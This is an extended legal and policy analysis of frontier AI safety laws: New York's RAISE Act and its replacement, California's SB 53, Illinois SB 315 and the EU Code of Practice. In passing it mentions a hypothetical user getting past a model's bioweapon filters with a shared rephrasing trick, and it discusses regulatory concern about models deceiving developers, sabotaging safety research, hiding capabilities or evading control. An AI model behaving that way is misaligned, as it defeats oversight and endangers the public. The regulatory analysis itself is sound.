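New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which contained a shorter version of SB 1047's ban and fewer supporting duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators had agreed to replace almost all of it with text that contains no ban.

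### The ban and its definitions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature, sets out the ban in section 1421(2). A company that meets the Act's size test "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of a critical harm. Like SB 1047, the bill left "unreasonable risk" to negligence law, but it gave courts less help because it had no list of considerations like California's and assigned no agency to explain the standard.

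A company met the size test, and so counted as a "large developer", if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on the computing for such models. The bill set the same computing and cost thresholds for a frontier model as SB 1047. It also counted any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Without this rule, a developer could have avoided the ban by releasing only a cheaper model distilled from a dangerous one.

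Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to money or property. The casualty figure made this definition easier to apply than the one in California's SB 1047, and the dollar figure was twice as high. The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model's conduct. The model's conduct counted if it occurred "with no meaningful human intervention" and would, if a person did it, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or abetting such a crime.

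Unlike SB 1047, the New York bill had no separate clauses for attacks on infrastructure or for other harms of comparable severity. Suppose a gang uses a model, step by step, to write and direct an attack that shuts down a power grid and causes $3 billion of damage. The gang uses none of the listed weapons, and its members intervene throughout, so the damage would probably not have been a critical harm under the New York bill, however much the model helped. However, the bill also had no exception for information that people could reasonably find elsewhere.

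### How far the ban covered internal use

The bill defined deploying a model as using it or making it foreseeably available to one or more third parties, except for training or developing the model, evaluating it "or other frontier models", or complying with federal or state law. Restricted releases and ordinary work inside the company therefore counted as deployment. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, remarks that the bill has no "internal use" requirements. That is true of its reporting rules, which did not require developers to send anyone regular assessments of internal risk, but not of the ban.

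The exceptions would have been hard to apply to AI-run research. As under SB 1047, using a model to build its successor would probably have fallen under the ban, but New York's wording would have let a developer use one frontier model to test the next. A laboratory would have struggled to separate building from testing if the same system wrote the code, ran the experiments and scored the results.

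SB 1047 had exempted only "reasonable" evaluation, but New York's bill omitted the word "reasonable". Its ban would therefore not have covered a test that put outsiders in serious danger, including an incident like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The developer might still have had to report such an incident, because the bill gave developers 72 hours to report events such as stolen model weights, failed controls or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

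The ban also had a geographic limit, because the Act applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A public release would almost certainly have reached users there. But if a company trained a model in another state and used it only in that state, the Act would not have applied until staff in a New York office began using the model.

### When another person does the harm

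Harm inflicted by a third party counted as critical harm only if it met three further conditions: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about, the third party's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The ban did not cover a harm that failed any of these conditions, so a developer could have disregarded it when deciding on a release.

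The version that the New York State Senate printed on June 3 required only that the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to do the harm. A new print introduced the stricter conditions on June 9, three days before the bill passed, according to the legislative tracker Open States.

A hypothetical case shows the difference they make. A man with some training in biology wants to make a weapon from a bacterium, but has failed for a year at one stage of production. A developer has released a model with filters that block questions about making such weapons. The man gets past the filters with a rephrasing trick widely shared online, the model solves his problem, and his weapon seriously injures 140 people. The harm is large enough to meet the law's threshold, it involves a type of weapon the law lists, and the model materially enabled it. The remaining question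 is whether the law would treat the harm as a result of the developer's activities.

The release was probably a substantial factor, because the man had been stuck for a year until the model helped him. The developer would have had a better argument if the man had needed only a fact found in textbooks, or if a rival's model had given him the same answer earlier. A court applying this condition would therefore have to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do, even though the bill had no express exception for public information.

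It is harder to say whether his conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence. A developer that builds filters against biological weapons has plainly foreseen that someone might try to make one. But very few users will try, and the developer could honestly say that it thought an attack unlikely. Suppose its experts had put the chance at 2 percent, with 10,000 deaths if an attack took place. The expected loss is

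0.02 × 10,000 = 200 deaths

Under the Hand formula, that would justify very costly precautions. But if "probable" means more likely than not, an attack of this kind could never have counted as a critical harm, so the ban would not have covered it. A court could have avoided that result by reading "probable consequence" more loosely, as an event that a sensible person would anticipate and guard against. It would have had good reason to do so, because the literal reading would exclude most weapon attacks from a law that names such weapons.

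The last condition depends on what else the developer could have done. In this case the trick was public, so the developer could have blocked it or watched for accounts that kept asking about the same bacterium. If the developer had installed every known safeguard and the man had discovered a new trick, only withholding the model would have stopped him, and it is unclear whether that counts as either a "safety protocol" or an "alternative design". If it is neither, the ban would not have covered the attack, even though this is where a ban adds most to a duty to install safeguards. A developer that had published the model's weights would have been in a weaker position, because it could have kept the weights private and offered the model through its own servers, which looks more like an ordinary security measure.

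None of the three conditions applied if a model caused the harm with no other person involved, so the ban was potentially stricter about loss of control than about misuse.

Gluck correctly says that the conditions raise the threshold for liability. But her chart reverses the last condition, so developers appear to be liable for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

### Whether the ban imposed strict liability

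The same chart lists the ban under the heading "Strict Liability". In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. The textbook example is a company that damages a neighbour's house while blasting rock.

Unlike strict liability, the RAISE Act's ban would have depended on fault. A judge would have had to decide whether releasing the model posed an unreasonable risk, regardless of whether a catastrophe followed. The bill also gave victims no new right to sue, so the 140 people in the example would have had to rely on existing law.

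The label fits better in another sense, because lawyers also call a rule strict when the state need not prove what the defendant knew or intended. The bill forbade developers to "knowingly" make false statements, but the ban contained no such word, so a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe could have broken it. This would be ordinary negligence if the court judged the risk by what a careful developer would have known at the time, but it would come close to liability without fault if the court also counted dangers that no test could then have revealed. The ban did not rule out the second approach, since it referred to the risk that deployment "would create" and did not mention the developer's care. If other people caused the harm, developers would have had some protection because the harm had to be reasonably foreseeable. If a model acted alone, they would have had to rely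 on how the court read "unreasonable".

"Strict prohibition", which Gluck uses elsewhere in the chart, is a better description than "strict liability", because the ban had no exception for developers that followed industry practice or their own safety plans. Some news coverage went further. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enabled. Both the text Hochul signed and the agreed replacement penalise a developer for breaking its own duties, and neither makes it liable simply because such an event occurs.

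### Enforcement and evidence

The Attorney General could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, depending on severity. Unlike SB 1047's main penalty, these fines did not depend on harm or imminent risk, so the state could have fined a developer for an unreasonable release that hurt nobody. But the maximum first fine was only 1% of the $1 billion in damage that counted as a critical harm. Developers would have worried more about an injunction, which the Attorney General could also have requested.

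The state would have had the developer's safety and security protocol as evidence. Before deploying a model, the developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for a fuller one. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This tied testing more closely to the ban than SB 1047 did, since SB 1047 required developers to assess the model's capability. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but it did not have to send anyone the results. If an existing protocol covered a new model, the Attorney General might not have heard about the release from the developer.

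The June 3 print of the bill would have required an independent audit every year and protected employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. In the print that passed, legislators kept the ban but dropped both provisions, which were two of the most likely ways for the state to find out that a developer had violated the ban.

Critics worried more that the bill gave the state too much power. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the power in the text, since the Attorney General could only bring a case and a judge would have decided it. The objection still has some merit in practice, because without official guidance or past rulings, a developer planning a release would have paid close attention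 to the views of the one official who could take it to court.

### How the governor negotiated the ban away

New York's customs gave Hochul a strong position. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained that lawmakers traditionally wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it, and that the governor can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. Hochul received the RAISE Act on December 9, almost six months after it passed. The governor can also agree to sign a bill if lawmakers promise to change it in the next session through a "chapter amendment".

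According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with text copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. The talks then seemed to stall, because she treated this as her best offer and legislators would not accept so much weakening. The eventual deal kept the Californian text as its base and added some stricter terms, including faster incident reports and more detailed safety plans, but left out the ban. It also replaced the test based on computing costs with one based on revenue, which may miss companies that spend heavily on training but earn little, including some in China.

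The deal cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, list the penalties among the main points on which Hochul pressed legislators. They also credit her with clarifying that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the June text already allowed this argument.

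Route Fifty reported that, in place of the ban, developers would only have to include a warning in their safety plans. The replacement that the New York State Senate passed as bill S8828 differs slightly from that account. It requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law sets no limit on the risk the company may accept. It also narrows "deploy" to making a model available to a third party, so internal use no longer counts as deployment.

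### Which text was law at each date

On December 19, 2025, Hochul signed the bill as passed in June, with the ban and the higher penalties. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that her approval memo made her signature conditional on the agreed changes, but those changes had not yet become law. Some accounts mixed the two versions. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gave the lower penalties as though they were already law, and Bloomberg Government gave the later start date of January 2027. But the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out that the revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

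Under the signed text, the Act took effect 90 days after it became law, on March 19, 2026, the date the law firm Alston & Bird gave. Bores had introduced the replacement bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in the New York State Assembly in January. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the Senate passed its version on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11. The bill went to Hochul on March 20, the day after the original Act took effect, and she signed it on March 27.

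Based on these dates, the original Act and its ban appear to have been in force for eight days, so it is not strictly accurate to say that New York removed the ban before it took effect. Those eight days probably made no practical difference, because both houses had already voted to replace the Act and developers had little reason to change their plans for a week.

One of the closing sections of the amending act, published by the New York State Senate, took effect at once and moved the start of the 2025 Act to January 1, 2027. The old text will be repealed and replaced with the new text on that same date. The original ban is therefore suspended until the end of 2026 and repealed on the day it would otherwise apply. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, an online copy of the statute, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) both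 give January 1, 2027 as the new text's effective date.

| Dates | Legal position | Ban in force? |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to December 18, 2025 | The legislature has passed the original bill, but the governor has not signed it | No |
| December 19, 2025 to March 18, 2026 | The original Act is law but has not taken effect | No |
| March 19 to March 26, 2026 | The original Act is in effect | Apparently yes |
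| March 27 to December 31, 2026 | The amending act has postponed the start date | No |
| From January 1, 2027 | The replacement takes effect | No |

### The reasons each side gave

In her approval memo, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) treats the alignment with California as her response to this problem. Her complaint is similar to the vagueness objection to SB 1047, but it was stronger in New York, where the bill gave courts less guidance. Legislators could have kept the ban and addressed the vagueness by listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable, or by telling an agency to explain them. The replacement creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write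 regulations, and that office could have issued the guidance.

Industry groups mostly argued for consistency between states. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the city, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Axios reports that lobbyists had pressed for uniform rules before the signing, and Hochul herself praised a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Uniform rules save money for companies that operate nationally, but that doesn't show that a ban is a bad rule. California's SB 53 was already law and had no ban, so the easiest way to make the two states' laws match was for New York to drop its ban.

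The sponsors had described the bill in terms of ordinary product safety. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. A later release on the Senate's website cited the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of advisers from 30 countries had warned of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The bill's definition of critical harm fitted biological attacks and loss of control better than hacking, since it probably excluded most hacking directed by people.

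Both sponsors presented the December deal as a victory. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". They based this on the shorter reporting deadline, the more detailed safety plans and the new office. None of these replaces the ban, because a developer could meet all its duties under the law and still release a model whose risk a court would have found unreasonable. But the sponsors may not have been able to get more. MultiState recalled that in 2023 the governor waited until December 22 to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, then vetoed it. If the RAISE Act had also been vetoed, New York would have had no frontier AI law. The law it has now, like those of California and Illinois, lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

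## California, New York and Illinois today: developers must follow their own published rules

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the meantime, a working group he had convened reported on how to regulate frontier models, and Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. New York copied most of the text into its amended RAISE Act, which on January 1, 2027 replaces the ban the state abandoned. Illinois did the same in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as one template with local additions. All three mainly require large developers to publish their own frontier AI frameworks and follow them.

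### Which risks and which developers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large harm. The risk must be that something the developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

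- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

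To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, a developer has to weigh it against the benefits of release and the burden of precautions. A risk is catastrophic in this sense if it is foreseeable and large enough to matter, which is an easier test to meet. But SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas a catastrophic risk only makes the model subject to the developer's own rules.

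The definition covers weapons better than New York's original one did. If a man injures 140 people with a biological weapon after getting a model's help, his attack no longer has to be a "probable consequence" of the model's release, because the amended Act dropped that condition, as Gluck notes. But if a gang directs a model step by step in an attack that does $3 billion in damage to a power grid, the definition probably still excludes the harm, because people oversee the attack throughout.

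The laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the SB 53 threshold from $100 million to meet industry objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A smaller company with an equally capable model must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release, such as the languages the model supports, but it does not need a framework. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention smaller companies.

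### From the threshold to the release decision

A frontier AI framework must cover ten topics. Four of them cover the steps towards releasing a model. The developer must explain what thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them. It must explain which safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it uses outsiders to assess both the risks and the safeguards. It must also explain how it reviews the risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other six topics are securing unreleased model weights, responding to incidents, managing risk from internal use, governance, following national and industry standards, and updating the framework.

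For the release decision, the law therefore requires a review and a description of it, but no particular outcome. One developer might promise to withhold any model whose residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is more than negligible, while another might say that its chief executive weighs the risk against commercial need. Both frameworks would satisfy this item. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Gluck adds that neither California nor New York requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each matter, while California asks how they "approach" it. Gluck doubts that the different verb matters much, but the words "in detail" would at least help New York's Attorney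 General challenge a framework that is only a few sentences long.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer does not have to give the state advance notice. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

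### How the laws treat internal use

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that runs a model only for its own staff does not have to issue a transparency report for it. The company's framework must still cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. None of the laws defines when internal use becomes extensive enough to need a review, so each developer can choose that point.

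Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish these assessments, but legislators amended the bill to keep them confidential. The New York State Senate text and the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also require developers to send summaries.

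| State | Who receives the summaries | Who can change the three-month schedule | Who else may see them under the law's express terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | The developer | Nobody |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer, if the office agrees | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The developer, if the agency agrees | Apparently the Attorney General, who shares the duty to restrict access |

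The officials who read the summaries can do little with them, especially in California. The Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to stop using a model, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessment. Only the Attorney General can sue. The law lets the office pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but does not mention the summaries. If a summary showed that a company gave a model more access to its systems than its framework allows, the official reading it would have evidence of a violation but no clear authority to send it to the Attorney General. The Attorney General's staff might argue that they have the "specific need to know" that the law requires for access. New York's law avoids this problem by requiring its office to consider passing the summaries to the Attorney General.

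Employees may be a better source of information. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. New York's amended RAISE Act has no such protection.

### Whether a promise can work as a ban

If a developer promises in its framework not to release models above some threshold, releasing one is illegal. These laws therefore look like a deployment ban with a standard set by the developer.

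Suppose a developer's framework covers models that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer promises to release such a model only if testers get past its filters in fewer than 1% of attempts. In May 2028, when all three laws are fully in effect, the developer finishes such a model, and testers get past its filters in 4% of attempts. A rival has just released a similar model, and the developer wants to release its own.

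If it releases the model on May 10 without changing its framework, it has committed a violation in every state where the law applies. For a nationwide release, the three attorneys general could each seek up to $1 million. Suppose the company also claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework. California could seek another $1 million for the false statement, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million each if their courts treated it as a subsequent violation. The most the company could owe is

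3 × $1 million + ($1 million + 2 × $3 million) = $10 million

For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is 2% of a year's revenue.

Now suppose that on May 9 the company raises its limit from 1% to 5%. It releases the model the next day, and on June 8 it publishes the new framework with a justification, just within the 30 days the laws allow. On a literal reading, the release is lawful. Nobody has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification, so citing the rival's release would apparently be enough.

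The company would take some risk by waiting to publish the new limit. For a month its website would show a limit that it no longer applied, and a court might find that misleading. A court might also hold that a developer must follow the framework it has published, so a change has no effect until it is published. The company could avoid both problems by publishing the new limit on May 9. It could not safely release the model first and amend the framework afterwards, because nothing in the laws suggests that a later change excuses an earlier breach.

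The new laws also don't provide for court orders to stop a release, the remedy developers had most reason to fear in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. The enforcement sections of SB 53 and New York's law provide only for fines, although Gluck lists injunctions among New York's remedies. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so California's Attorney General might try to stop a release under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but it is uncertain whether a judge would order this.

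Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid towards the regulator's costs. This is the one situation in which these states forbid deployment outright. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so a developer can meet the requirements however dangerous its model is.

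A ban under these laws therefore lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. But the laws do make it harder to abandon a limit quietly, because customers, journalists and legislators can read the company's reasons, and so can a court if the model later causes harm. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to existing law, so negligence law still applies, and under Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* a company cannot set its own standard of care. If the company loosened a limit just before a release, a jury might treat that as strong evidence of carelessness.

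### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over a framework's wording arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

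OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

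The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. The group also argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

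In court, a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 does not specify whether ambiguous wording should be read for or against the developer. If judges accept a developer's later account of what it intended, developers will have a reason to write vaguely. Judges could instead borrow the contract-law rule that ambiguous terms are read against whoever drafted them. OpenAI's sincerity would help it only in part, because the good-faith exception covers statements about compliance, not a failure to comply. If the explanation in the safety report changed what the framework required, it was also arguably a material modification, which the company had to publish as such and justify.

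The two sides could argue all this without discussing how dangerous the release was. Under SB 1047's ban, the missing safeguards would have mattered only if releasing the model without them created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, OpenAI could be fined for a harmless release if it broke the company's framework, and could avoid a fine for a reckless release if it followed the framework.

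### What Illinois's auditors will check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From January 1, 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year. This is the first such requirement in the country, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have started in 2030.

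Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor checks whether the developer has published a complete framework, followed it, issued its transparency reports, sent in its internal-use summaries and avoided false statements. The audit report must explain any material departure from these duties. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given the responsible senior staff real authority. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends the same copy to the state, so the Attorney General may know less than the auditor.

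The auditors do not have to test any model, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models". They also do not judge whether the developer's thresholds are low enough, whether the remaining risk is reasonable or whether the company should have released the model. The audit's stated scope excludes the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the Act. The audit is annual and not a condition of release, so it may happen months after a model has reached the public. In the pathogen example, an auditor would record a release at 4% as a material departure from a limit of 1%, but the same release would pass if the company had first published a new limit of 5%.

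Audits should help most when a framework can be read in more than one way. An auditor examining a release like that of GPT-5.3-Codex would have to decide what the framework required, and would have access to internal test results that the Midas Project did not have. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

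### Evidence first, or a minimum standard first

California's legislature justified SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This approach is attractive because there is no accident record from which to estimate how likely a given release is to end in catastrophe. A legislature that wrote a limit into statute now would be partly guessing, and it might be slow to correct the guess. Developers can revise a test as soon as they find that it misses something. Officials can compare the frameworks and collect incident reports, then set firmer rules later.

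The approach was also politically feasible. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the bill passed even though the main trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since modeled laws on it.

However, the law is a weaker source of evidence than its findings suggest. While narrowing SB 53, legislators limited several kinds of "critical safety incident" to events that cause harm. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The only category that clearly covers near misses is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had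 to report it only if it fitted that category. Developers can therefore lawfully keep many near misses to themselves, even though near misses are the most useful evidence about catastrophes that have not happened yet.

Critics' main objection is that the laws set no minimum standard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 required little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes the sponsor of SB 315 as saying that it puts "responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", but the law lets developers choose the safeguards they must describe and apply. The law also exposes careful companies more than careless ones. A developer that promises a 1% limit can be found in violation at 4%, while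 one that promises to "consider the results of testing" can hardly be found in violation at all. Publicity or the fear of a negligence suit may restrain the second company, but neither depends on how strict its framework is.

The California legislature seems to have recognised the gap. It stated in SB 53 that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not make due care a duty. State officials cannot easily add that duty. California's Department of Technology will recommend each year which models and developers the law should cover, but SB 53 does not require it to recommend what frameworks should contain. New York's new office can recommend changes to the Act and write rules to implement it, though the additional requirements the Act mentions concern reporting and publication. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the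 Department of Financial Services may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. A limit on acceptable risk would probably still need a new statute. The firm warns that even the present laws could face a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

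## The European Union: release only if the systemic risk is acceptable

The AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess the models' risks, as the three American states do. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also agreed to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand their reasons, test the model and require them to take it off the market.

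### The duty in the Act

The Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and the European Commission can add other models. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer cannot contest it by citing safeguards, because the Commission holds that a risk under control must still be managed.

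Systemic risk is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it covers much more than critical harm.

Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, gives developers of these models four duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its "development, the placing on the market, or the use". The article does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards, and it never expressly forbids a release. A developer could argue that it complied by assessing a risk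 and reducing it somewhat.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills this gap for companies that voluntarily sign it. The Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The acceptance decision, step by step

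A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. An attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model step by step counts as a large-scale cyberattack, though the American definitions probably leave it out. The signatory then works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

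The developer must compare the results with the tiers defined in its framework. A tier is a level of risk described mainly by what a model can do, such as guiding a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. For risks outside the list of four, a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The framework must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

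Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. The developer has to describe how it uses the tiers to reach a decision and justify why that method keeps the risk acceptable. A model with dangerous abilities can pass if the safeguards are strong enough. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, suggested a simpler and stricter rule than the Code's. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

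When it applies its criteria, the developer must leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed something, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer accepts a filter that fails in up to 5% of attempts, and its testers get past the filter in 4%. If attackers got past the filters on its earlier models twice as often as its testers had, the more realistic figure is

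2 × 4% = 8%

and the model fails. The Code specifically mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as something the margin should reflect, but leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

The developer must find each risk acceptable, and the overall risk as well. Risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together, though the Code gives no method for combining them.

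Only then may the developer continue to develop the model, offer it on the market or use it. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must first bring it down. In particular, it must:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (for example through licences or limits on use), withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
2. add safeguards against misuse, malfunction or theft;
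3. identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance decision.

Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have it. Neither does much about weights that strangers have downloaded. The Code therefore requires safeguards suited to how the developer distributes the model, and suggests that a developer might withhold the weights at first.

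### How "acceptable" differs from "unreasonable"

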